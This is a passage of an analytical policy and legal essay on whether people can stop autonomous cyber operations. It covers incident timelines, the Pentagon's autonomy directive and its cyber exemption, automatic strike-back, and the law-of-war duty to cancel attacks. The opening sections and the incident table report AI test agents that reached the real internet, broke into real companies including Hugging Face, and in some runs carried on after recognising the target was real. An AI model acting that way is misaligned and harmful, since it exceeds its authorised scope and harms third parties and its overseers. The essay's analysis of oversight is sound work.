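In another case, the agent stopped itself. It had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and ended the attack. An older model recognised that its target was real in all four relevant runs, but carried on. A third suspected early on that it was using the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. But because the agents reacted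 so differently to similar evidence, the incidents at least show that an agent's judgement can't replace an off-switch.

### Was noticing the slow part?

Human reaction time hardly mattered in the cases where a person stopped the system. A reaction time of a quarter of a second is about one ten-thousandth of Knight's 45 minutes, and faster reflexes would not have changed any of the dates in the AI cases. The cases might also suggest that most of the delay comes from failing to notice the problem.

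The claim about noticing fits Anthropic's evaluations best, where at least 12 weeks passed before anyone looked and about a day passed after that. It also seems to fit OpenAI's case. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the alert came 11 days later, and OpenAI contained them a day after that. If the same alert had come on 8 July and the response had again taken a day, OpenAI would have stopped the agents on 9 July, two days before they ran anything on Hugging Face's servers. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the activity on 19 July was more conspicuous and Hugging Face's announcement helped staff recognise it.

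But people at OpenAI had noticed warning signs much earlier. The responders on 27 June investigated the alert, correctly identified its source and decided to let the test continue. The team that saw the messages in late May had information that the leaders of the July response lacked. In terms of the steps in Section 2, these were failures to understand, to decide, and to get information to the people with authority. The failures are easier to see in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is meant to produce suspicious activity.

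Knight and WannaCry fit the claim less well. Knight did miss its early warnings, but its staff knew during the 45 minutes that something was wrong and could not find the cause. WannaCry's victims knew about the attack within hours, but had no way to stop it until Hutchins found one. In both cases, a prepared way to stop the system would have saved more time than a better alarm.

Immediate detection does not guarantee success either. If Hugging Face had detected the first command on 11 July immediately but then taken a day to respond, as OpenAI did, the agents would still have gained administrator-level access about 11 hours before the response was complete.

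The price jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted are the clearest exception, because they ended too soon for anyone to intervene. The comparison is biased against such short events, since a human stopping time can be measured only when an event lasts long enough for a person to stop it. A list of human stops will therefore always make reaction time look unimportant, and the conclusion that understanding takes longer than reacting applies only to operations that last for minutes or longer.

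### How far the cases bear on a state weapon

None of these systems was a known state weapon. WannaCry comes closest, since the US and British governments blamed North Korea for it, but it was built to extort money and spread without regard to military targets. The hackers in the espionage campaign may have worked for a state, but they aimed to steal information.

In one respect, it would be harder for a state to stop its system than it was for the AI companies to stop theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the models and could end the test runs, and no opponent was trying to cut them off. A has neither advantage inside B's network. If an owner with such good access can overlook its agents for weeks, good access would not be enough for A either.

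In another respect the comparison is too pessimistic. The companies were running huge numbers of routine tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An armed force attacking twelve missile sites would probably assign people to watch the operation and give one of them authority to stop it. That should shorten the delay considerably, provided they receive useful information about the operation.

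Mistakes are harder to spot when the system is a weapon. Nearly all of Knight's trades in those 45 minutes were mistakes, and so was every break-in by a test agent, but A's program is supposed to do harm. When a missile site goes silent, A's operators see a success, even if an airport has just lost its radar picture. An alarm that goes off whenever something stops working would be useless to them, because it would also go off when the program hits its intended target.

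A's attack blocks one site every half hour. If A took 45 minutes from the first site to stop the program, as Knight did, the program would have blocked two of the twelve sites. With WannaCry's delay of seven hours, it would have blocked all twelve. These comparisons assume that the order to stop gets through, which was never in doubt for Knight.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS, warns that AI systems could in future carry out whole cyberattacks at machine speed, for example to support an invasion, and make it harder for people to de-escalate. The Hugging Face case gives this some support, though more because of confusion than speed. For a week after the attack ended, neither the victim nor the agents' owner knew whose agents had carried it out. Schneier suggests that if the model had been Chinese, the attack would have caused an international crisis. Two governments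 in that position might have had to decide how to respond before either knew the attack was an accident.

The table below gives the delays in each case. Times for the two market incidents are New York time.

| Case | Began | Someone noticed | Stopped | What stopped it | Start to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 crash (E-Minis) | 2:32 p.m. | Within minutes, as prices fell | 2:45:28 p.m. | Automatic five-second pause | 13 minutes |
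| Knight Capital, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | Soon after the opening; staff had ignored earlier emails | About 10:15 a.m. | Staff at the firm | 45 minutes |
| Price jumps, 2006–2011 | Various | Nobody in time | Before anyone could act | Ended without human intervention | Under 1.5 seconds |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Morning of 12 May | Within hours | Same afternoon, for most new copies | A researcher registered a web address | About 7 hours |
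| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Not public | Mid-September | About ten days after detection | Anthropic banned the accounts | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 13 July | Many runs ended; staff cut network access | About 2 days |
| The same agents, as seen by OpenAI | 8 July 2026, after earlier episodes from May | 19 July; staff had seen earlier signs | First containment on 20 July | Staff stopped the tests and cut access | 12 days |
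| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | April | 23 July | Before anyone noticed | Runs ended, one because the agent stopped itself | Runs: not public; discovery: 12 to 16 weeks |

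## Why are cyber operations treated differently from other autonomous weapons?

If a US armed force builds a missile that chooses its own targets, Pentagon policy requires a clear way for operators to deactivate it. The policy doesn't apply to a program that chooses its own targets inside an opponent's network. The Pentagon seems to have left cyber out mainly so that it could finish the policy. The strongest argument of principle for treating cyber differently is speed, but speed justifies automatic blocking on one's own network much better than it justifies automatic attacks on someone else's.

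### The US directive and its exemption

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete an engagement in the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon. Unless an exception applies, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

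The earlier version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons did not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The new wording sounds slightly broader, but the department did not present it as a change.

The exemption leaves open whether cyber capabilities can be weapons. The 2023 list of exemptions has a separate entry for systems "that are not weapon systems", which would already cover cyber capabilities if none of them counted as weapons. This is only a hint about what the drafters thought, because the list also has a separate entry for unarmed platforms, which the same wording would seem to cover.

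The directive's requirements depend on the means of attack, even when the effect is the same. Suppose the United States wants to cut off a missile site's communications. It could use a jammer that picks its own targets and drowns out their radio signals. Under the 2012 text, non-lethal force such as electronic attack can be used against equipment without senior approval, but the jammer would still need realistic testing and a way for operators to deactivate it. A program that cut off the same site through its computer network would be exempt from all of these requirements.

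The exemption would matter more if the directive were stricter. Human Rights Watch points out that neither version defines an "appropriate" level of judgement or makes clear who decides. According to a Pentagon spokesperson, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review as of 2019.

The directive might not protect the airport in the hypothetical case even if it covered cyber operations. The 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version refers instead to force used against such people or objects. State A means to attack the seventh missile site, and the airport loses its radar picture as a side effect. That could count as an unintended engagement under the 2012 definition, but probably not under the 2023 one. A Pentagon official said the change was intended to broaden the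 definition, though Human Rights Watch reads it as narrower.

### Why the drafters left cyber out

Vignard cites people familiar with the drafting, who said cyber was excluded for practical reasons and not on principle. They said it raised special issues that would have delayed a policy the Pentagon urgently needed for its new robotic systems. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, similarly writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a policy on autonomy was hard enough to get through the bureaucracy, and that adding cyber would have brought in many more offices with a stake in it. The two accounts may not be independent, since Vignard's unnamed sources could include Scharre or his colleagues.

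At the time, Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* interpreted the exemption as a way to give military programmers more freedom to automate. It cited Plan X, a Pentagon programme to build a system for planning and launching cyber operations. For this programme, the Pentagon was asking developers how planners could mark actions for software to carry out without an operator watching, and how a mission could continue autonomously if communications failed.

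The 2012 directive was more cautious about armed drones. A semi-autonomous drone that lost contact was not allowed to choose targets that a person had not already selected. Plan X could have followed the same rule, because a mission can continue without choosing new targets, but the exemption meant that it didn't have to. This doesn't show that the drafters exempted cyber to help Plan X, since an exemption made to save time could also have given programmers more freedom.

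Lack of time is a much weaker explanation for the 2023 version, which came more than ten years later. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, gave a different reason in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department did not think this one needed a cyber requirement.

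### The other US rules

Horowitz didn't name the policies, and some of the most important are secret. In October 2012, a month before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, President Obama signed a classified order on cyber operations, which Edward Snowden later leaked. It required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with another classified order, NSPM-13, which reportedly lets the defence secretary approve many operations without going through the White House.

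Congress has added rules that require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 48 hours about certain sensitive cyber operations and any use of a cyber capability as a weapon. The Pentagon must also send the committees the results of its legal reviews of such weapons.

These rules mostly determine who approves an operation and who is told about it afterwards, not whether it must have an off-switch. A general who properly approves A's program and reports it on time may still have no way to stop it.

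Pentagon policy on AI comes closer to requiring an off-switch. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for all its AI, which the 2023 directive repeats. One is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. An AI agent in a cyber operation should therefore have an off-switch even though the directive exempts it. But a principle is weaker than a rule that specifies tests and names the officials who must approve the weapon. The principle also doesn't clearly cover a program like A's, which has a list of targets and a trigger but no AI.

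### The 2026 review

The exemption may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum didn't mention the cyber exemption. The deadline was 3 September, but two weeks later Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as current policy. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publishing it.

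The memorandum could support a broader exemption because it calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers. It could also support a narrower one because it requires all AI used for national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". That requirement has no exception for cyber operations, though the classified annex that the memorandum called for could contain one.

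The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. In the espionage campaign described in Section 5, Anthropic stopped the attackers by banning their accounts. If US forces were running a cyber operation on a company's model, the company could not cut off their access without that approval, so the military would need its own way to stop the system and staff who knew when to use it.

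A U.S. Senate panel approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to include safeguards in the 2027 defence bill.

### Separate talks at the UN

The UN also separates the two subjects. It took up cyber security first, through a Russian-sponsored resolution in 1998. According to Vignard, the expert groups that followed had only 15 to 25 member states, met behind closed doors and allowed no observers. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, and campaigners and outside experts took part from the start. Foreign ministries usually sent diplomats from different sections to the two sets of talks.

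As a result, human control and the legal review of new weapons were major topics in the weapons talks but absent from the cyber groups. In 2016 the weapons treaty's members noted the risks that cyber operations pose "in relation to" autonomous weapons. That wording sounds more like a worry about someone hacking a drone than about software being the weapon itself.

The UN opened the cyber talks to all its members in 2019 by creating a new group, which states agreed in July 2025 to replace with a permanent forum. But autonomous weapons and cyber operations are still discussed separately, and a program like A's may not be addressed in either set of talks. Diplomats in the weapons talks can regard it as a cyber matter, while those in the cyber talks are not used to asking who can switch it off.

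### Is cyber different in principle?

One argument for treating cyber operations differently is that worms already select their own victims, and security software blocks files and connections, without human approval. A rule that covered all such software would be unworkable, particularly if three senior officials had to approve each program twice. Cyber units may also need to rewrite a tool within hours when an opponent repairs the flaw it relies on, but the 2023 directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms or targets change substantially.

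This is a good argument against applying the whole approval process to every cyber tool. But security software is not a weapon, so the directive would exempt it anyway. Autonomous worms are also not acceptable just because they are common. Landmines also act alone, and many states have banned those that target people. A narrower rule could cover only software that damages or disables someone else's systems, and could let units make routine changes without a new review.

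Another argument is that cyber operations rarely kill anyone, which is true of the known cases, although indirect deaths are hard to count. In 2020 a German woman died after ransomware forced a hospital in Düsseldorf to turn her ambulance away, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay caused her death. A low death toll is a reason for lighter rules, which the directive already has for non-lethal weapons. The jammer can skip senior approval but still needs an off-switch, and the same could apply to a program that blocks messages.

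Some cyber effects are also reversible, as Section 4 explains, but many are not. In February 2022, an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers wiped the software on tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network. Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacements. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which was not a party to the war. Reversibility is a good reason to treat some cyber operations more leniently, but not to exempt all of them.

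Finally, secrecy makes common rules difficult. An opponent who learns which flaw a program exploits can repair it and make the program useless, whereas knowing how a missile works may not be enough to stop it. States therefore have good reason to refuse inspections, and without them it is hard to know whether others are following a treaty. But secrecy doesn't explain why a state would exempt its programs from its own rules, because a body like the Pentagon can review a weapon without describing it publicly. When a civil society group asked whether any weapon had gone through the senior review, an official refused to comment on individual systems.

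Each of these arguments supports an exception for some cyber operations, but not for all of them. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the debate should cover more than how autonomous a system is. According to Military Times, he wanted policymakers to ask what happens when it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Both questions apply as much to a program in a missile site's network as to a missile.

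### Is human review too slow?

The argument from speed is stronger because it is often correct. A filter would be practically useless if defenders had to approve each block. The fastest Slammer-infected machine described in Section 2 sent 26,000 probes a second. A filter that reacts in 200 microseconds would let about five of them through, while a person who takes ten minutes would let through 15.6 million.

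The directive already exempts autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks from the senior review, provided an operator supervises them. The Pentagon could treat network defences in the same way. Where human approval is too slow, that justifies replacing it with supervision, but not dropping every other requirement.

Speed also matters much less for some responses than for others. Strike-back automatically launches a cyber operation against the system from which an attack appears to come, as Snowden alleged the NSA's MonsterMind would do. The table below compares blocking with three possible purposes of strike-back.

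| Response | What the defender must know first | What microseconds gain over ten minutes | If the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic on one's own network | The traffic looks dangerous | Often almost everything | A legitimate user loses access |
| Disable the attacking machine | Which machine it is and who else uses it | Little if blocking works, more in a flood of traffic | A bystander's machine fails |
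| Delete stolen data | Where the data went and whether copies exist | Something, if the thief hasn't copied it yet | A bystander loses files |
| Punish the attacker | Who ordered the attack | Nothing | The wrong country suffers |

Blocking traffic on one's own network requires the least certainty. If a filter handles a million connections a day and wrongly blocks one in 10,000, users lose 100 connections a day, which staff can restore. Mistakes can still be serious, for example if the filter locks engineers out of a power station's controls. An opponent can also cause them deliberately by faking an attack from a company the defender depends on, tricking the filter into blocking that company. Even a blocking system therefore needs limits and an off-switch.

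Punishment requires the most certainty about who attacked, and establishing that can take a long time. The US government took 25 days to publicly blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and about seven months for the WannaCry attack. Officials often know who was responsible before they say so publicly, so these figures overstate how long the investigations took. But even if a government needs only one day, a response within 200 microseconds would come before the evidence, and waiting ten minutes for a person to approve the response would add less than 1 percent to the delay.

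An early guess about who is behind a cyber intrusion can be badly wrong. In February 1998, intruders broke into US military networks while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, and part of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. After about three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker who had helped them. An automatic counterattack could have hit the provider in the Emirates, even though it had not attacked anyone.

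### The best case for strike-back

Supporters can reply that a defender doesn't need to know who ordered an attack to stop it, just as a soldier under fire shoots at the gun without first finding out who gave the order. If blocking the attack at the edge of the network isn't enough, disabling the machine that sends it may be the quickest way to stop it. This argument is strongest for a flood of traffic that fills the defender's connection before any filter can act. But such floods usually come from thousands of hijacked machines, whose owners are victims too, and internet providers can often filter the traffic without damaging anyone's computer.

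Strike-back also harms the attacker, which blocking can't do. The AI agent in Columbus's account tried another method 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it. A defender who only blocks has to succeed every time, because the attacker can keep trying with little effort. Disabling the server that directs a thousand agents could stop all of them.

The case is strongest when people have done the investigation beforehand. Suppose B's analysts spend months mapping the servers that A uses for its attacks, checking that no hospital or business shares them, and preparing a way to disable each one. If an attack then comes from one of those servers, an automatic response is far less likely to hit a bystander. The analysts make their judgement before the attack, as people do when they give an ordinary autonomous weapon a target list, and in both cases the information may be out of date when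 the weapon acts. For example, A may have given up a server last week, and a clinic may now be using it.

Even then, B may not need to respond in microseconds. If blocking holds off the attack for ten minutes, a person can check whether the server has changed hands. Automatic strike-back has an advantage only when blocking fails, the harm is immediate and serious, and disabling a known machine would prevent it. Such cases may exist, but they are a small part of network defence.

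### What the DARPA contests show about speed

Software that strikes back at an unfamiliar machine must also find a way into it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two contests that give some idea of how long this takes.

In 2016, seven computers competed in Las Vegas in the Cyber Grand Challenge, with no human help during the contest. Each had to find flaws in a set of programs, repair its own copies and exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies. DARPA's goal, in a description Vignard quotes, was for machines to find and patch flaws "within seconds" instead of the usual months. The programs were simpler than most real software because DARPA had them written for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams and came last.

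The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software. According to DARPA, the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

The average today is probably shorter because AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but 45 minutes is 13.5 million times as long as 200 microseconds. Finding a new flaw and writing software to exploit it are different tasks from repairing one, but neither contest provides evidence that a machine can do them in microseconds. A strike-back system that responds that fast must rely on a method somebody prepared in advance, or on something crude such as flooding the other machine with traffic.

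The contests also show where human review does become a bottleneck. If a person needs ten minutes to check a repair that took 45 minutes to produce, the delay grows by 22 percent, which most organisations could accept. But one person checking all 43 repairs would need more than seven hours, and attackers could exploit the flaws in the meantime. Letting software install routine repairs on its owner's network therefore seems reasonable if staff can undo them, more because of the number of repairs than the speed of each one.

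### Losing the race or starting a war

By 2026 US military planners were applying the argument from speed well beyond network defence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so the response doesn't contradict what the doctrine says about future ones.

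The argument is that a side that waits for people will lose to one that doesn't. Like the tempo objection in Section 2, it is persuasive for defending one's own network but weak for a planned attack like A's or a response meant as punishment.

The opposing fear is that automatic responses could start a conflict nobody wanted. Snowden warned that a MonsterMind error could lead to missiles and bombs, and Scharre writes of a "flash war", by analogy with the market's flash crash. Suppose A and B both strike back automatically, and a criminal routes an attack on B through a computer in A. B's system hits that computer, A's system detects an attack and hits back, and so on. If each strike takes 30 milliseconds to cross an ocean and each response takes 200 microseconds, the two systems could exchange about 18,000 strikes in the 541 seconds that A's operators needed to stop their program in Section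 2.

Whether the exchange grows depends on how many new strikes each strike provokes on average. If the average is 0.8, a single strike leads to about five in total and the exchange dies out. If it is 1.2, the fiftieth round, a second and a half after the start, would contain about 9,100 strikes. Nobody knows the real average, but it would probably fall quickly because each side would run out of machines it knew how to attack. A cap of ten automatic strikes a day on each side would end the exchange at 20 strikes. But each government would have to trust its own cap, since no neutral operator could pause both systems the way a stock exchange pauses trading.

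Even without a long exchange, one strike on a hospital could lead to disaster if the other government believes it was deliberate. Its leaders might then retaliate with ordinary weapons, and this escalation would happen at human speed.

States have carried out cyber operations against one another for more than two decades, and none is known to have started a war. This is decent evidence that governments tend to respond with restraint. But people made those decisions, often after weeks of investigation, so the record is weak evidence of what would happen if software responded before anyone had investigated. In the 1998 case, three weeks of investigation showed that the intrusions were the work of teenagers rather than an Iraqi attack.

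A human approval step helps only if the person uses the time to find out more. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". An officer who has five seconds to decide and sees the wrong country named on the screen will probably approve the wrong strike. For strike-back, the useful rule is to wait until someone has checked who owns the machine and who else depends on it. The defender can keep blocking the attack in the meantime.

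## Does the law of war require that someone can stop the attack?

The law of war requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. No general rule requires every weapon to have an off-switch, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to call off an attack implies such a requirement. The best argument that it sometimes does is that an attacker who could have used a weapon that people can stop has a poor excuse for using one that is too fast for them to stop.

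### The duty to cancel or suspend

The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Before an attack, the people who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

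The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds all states. Under the customary rule, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. State A can therefore argue that frequent contact with its program would reveal the program to B's technicians, but it can't reject a precaution merely because it is inconvenient.

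The commander who learns about the airport during the raid doesn't automatically have to stop the program. Under the rule, the commander weighs military advantage against deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so the loss of the radar picture counts only if it could foreseeably lead to one of these, for example through a collision. The ICRC includes such indirect harm. It also accepts that an attacker may judge the advantage of one strike as part of the larger attack. Its example of autonomous munitions launched at radars during an assault on an air-defence system is close to A's plan.

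If the commander's advisers think a collision is very unlikely, the expected harm may not be excessive. She must still minimise that harm where feasible. If the raid can succeed with the seventh site working, sparing that site is an obvious way to do so.

The ICRC says attackers must do everything feasible to gather up-to-date information, both before the launch and during the attack. So although the duty to stop an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent", A's staff can't simply plead ignorance if they never recheck their targets during the seven quiet weeks.

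### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

The duty to cancel covers only attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A strike-back can therefore be an attack even if it is defensive. But states disagree about which cyber operations count as violence. Israel has said that a cyber operation is an attack only if the attacker expects physical damage. France includes operations that stop equipment from performing its function, even temporarily.

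The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of international law and cyber operations, reports positions in between. Most of its experts would include a loss of function that requires new physical parts, and some would include one that requires reinstalling software. The table applies the three readings, assuming that no injury or physical damage follows unless the row mentions it.

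| Operation | Physical damage only | Loss of function that needs repair | Any loss of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a missile site's messages | Not an attack | Not an attack | Attack |
| Overwriting the site's software | Not an attack | Disputed | Attack |
| Breaking machinery, as Stuxnet did | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Striking back by wiping the attacking machine | Not an attack | Disputed | Attack |
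| Blocking traffic on one's own network | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |

On the narrowest reading, the duty to cancel wouldn't apply to most of what A's program does. A would still have to take "constant care" to spare civilians, because that duty covers all military operations. Constant care could support keeping an off-switch, but it is vague and doesn't mention cancellation. All these rules apply only in an armed conflict, so a peacetime strike-back raises different legal questions about sovereignty and the use of force.

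### When the attack begins

How long A must be ready to cancel its attack depends on when the attack starts. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when that is. It argues that each engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because people can make the required legal judgements only before they hand over control to it. It cites a 1996 treaty on landmines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply from the moment somebody lays the mine.

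If the ICRC is right, A's attack on the first missile site lasts seven weeks and 200 microseconds, and A must cancel it if a serious enough problem becomes apparent at any point in that time. If the attack begins only at the trigger, the duty to cancel that engagement lasts 200 microseconds, which is too short for anyone to fulfil it.

The ICRC's reading oddly implies that A spends seven weeks attacking B while nothing happens to B. But the alternative would let attackers shorten the duty by choosing faster weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to protect civilians. The ICRC's reading also requires A's commander, before activating the program, to be satisfied that every strike that might follow would be lawful, whatever sets it off. She must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike, which becomes harder the longer the program waits.

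### Must a person be able to step in at the moment of engagement?

The full case against microsecond weapons goes like this:

1. An attacker must stop an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful.
2. Only a person can judge whether an attack is lawful.
3. So a person must be able to stop each engagement until the moment it happens.
4. Nobody can stop an engagement that happens within microseconds of its trigger.
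5. So a weapon that engages within microseconds of its trigger is unlawful.

Article 57 supports the first claim, and the arithmetic in Section 2 supports the fourth. The dispute is about whether the law requires human judgement at all and, if so, whether that judgement has to come at the last moment.

The ICRC thinks the law requires human judgement (see Section 4). Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor who advised US commanders in Iraq and the Balkans, wrote the chapter on autonomy and precautions in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume. He has argued that the law of war doesn't require human judgement for its own sake, as long as the attack complies with the rules. The wording of Article 57 partly supports both views. It addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies people, but the clause on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must do it.

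Who is right may depend on what is being judged. Software can check whether an address belongs to one of twelve missile sites, probably more reliably than a tired officer can. But to judge whether a small risk to an airliner is excessive compared with the benefit of a raid, it has to apply a threshold that somebody chose beforehand, perhaps for a different raid.

Even if only a person can judge, she may not have to do so at the last moment. The thrown stone in Section 4 is a lawful weapon, although nobody can call it back. The ICRC replies that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack continues after launch. Defenders of built-in checks can answer that a circuit breaker cancels the attack when the problem becomes apparent, and does so faster than a person could. But a circuit breaker may miss unforeseen problems, which are a large part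 of the reason the duty continues after launch.

The law of war therefore doesn't require that a person always be able to stop each engagement, and the ICRC doesn't claim that it does. The ICRC says that if users can't monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time, the weapon must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. But it also says that these features alone don't satisfy the duty to take precautions.

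The ICRC's argument about the choice of weapon avoids the problem with the thrown stone. Feasibility depends on what the attacker could have done when choosing the weapon, as well as on what is possible after triggering it, so the attacker can't choose a weapon that nobody can stop and then argue that stopping it wasn't feasible. If another feasible weapon would have allowed a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm, the rules may require the attacker to choose it.

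This argument is persuasive in A's case. Its program waits half an hour between sites, so an operator could send a separate command for each one without slowing the attack. A's best defence is that the commands might not get through, or might reveal the program. That is a legitimate military consideration, but A would have to show that the risk was real. If A needed all twelve sites down within a second, it couldn't approve them one by one, but it could still have a person start the attack instead of letting B's radar trigger it.

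Lawyers also disagree about how much weight speed should get. Peter Margulies, another American law professor, first published his chapter for the same volume under the title *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain: Balancing Proportionality and the Need for Speed*. In earlier work, he proposed that commanders owe "dynamic diligence", meaning that they should keep reassessing an autonomous weapon and adjusting its operating limits. Under this standard, what happens in the final microseconds matters less than how recently people checked the weapon. Speed can also protect civilians, for example when a fast response stops an attack on a hospital's network.

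Some scholars take a position between Jensen's and a strict requirement of real-time control. They accept that software could lawfully attack without it in a very narrow set of cases. The target would have to be a military system that people had validated beforehand and that had no connection to civilian networks. The surroundings would have to be stable, and the software would have to be predictable and abort in case of doubt. In most other cases, they think a person must keep some control during the engagement, because so many networks serve both soldiers and civilians.

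### Applying the views to a strike-back

Suppose A and B are at war, and B has a system that wipes an attacking machine 200 microseconds after it detects an attack. Suppose also that wiping the machine legally counts as an attack. One version of the system strikes only servers that B's analysts have identified as A's. The other strikes whatever machine the traffic comes from.

The second version looks unlawful on every view described here. B hasn't verified that the target is military, and a faster or more reliable computer wouldn't change that. The ICRC says that activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could set it off would be an indiscriminate attack. The same reasoning applies to a system that would hit a hijacked hospital computer.

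Jensen's approach would seem to allow the strike using the prepared list if B's checks make compliance reliable, but Margulies's would also require B to keep the list up to date. If 1 percent of the listed servers change hands each week, a day-old list will be wrong about 1 server in 700, and a ten-week-old list will be wrong about nearly 1 in 10. The software would respond equally fast with either list, but the older one would be much harder to defend.

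Scholars who take a middle position would want a person in control at all times when software reacts to an attack that nobody planned for. But they also say that the law requires real-time control only where it would effectively reduce harm, and a person can't affect a strike that takes 200 microseconds. Read literally, this would remove the requirement just where people have the least control. The more sensible reading is that B should not use the weapon if the situation calls for human control and the weapon makes that control impossible.

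Under the ICRC's approach, the duty to choose the less harmful method may rule out the automatic strike if blocking the traffic would protect B while a person checked the server. The ICRC also wants a new treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, and ICRC (2026) repeated this recommendation before the September talks in Geneva. Many of A's servers would probably not qualify as targets under that limit, because a rented commercial server is a military target only while A uses it for military purposes. The limit is only a proposal, and existing law allows attacks on objects that are military because of how the enemy uses them.

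The duty to cancel matters more in practice after the first strike. B runs the system on its own equipment, so it can feasibly switch it off. If a strike hits a clinic that has taken over one of A's old servers, B must stop any further strikes that it now knows would be unlawful. To do that, B needs staff who would find out about the clinic and have the authority to act.

### What a legal review would have to examine

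Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol have the same duty, and only a few states have publicly reviewed cyber capabilities.

Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two Australian specialists in weapons law, set out a nine-step review in another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume. Reviewers start by establishing what the code does, how far its behaviour can change, what safeguards it has, and how it interacts with its operators and the network around it. They then define the software's normal or expected use and decide whether it is a new weapon. After that, they check it against bans on particular weapons, the general bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary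 suffering, and other international and domestic law.

For A's program, reviewers would need to test the off-switch as well as the attack. They should measure how long a stop order takes to work and check whether it works between blocking a site and overwriting its software. They should also cut connections on the test network to see what the program does when it loses contact, because the real network will lose connections and a design document that describes an off-switch is little evidence that it will work when that happens.

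Testing gives them only limited evidence. If the program selects the right target in all of 300 independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one mistake across twelve sites would still be about 11 percent. The test result also applies only if the test network resembles B's network, which A may know little about.

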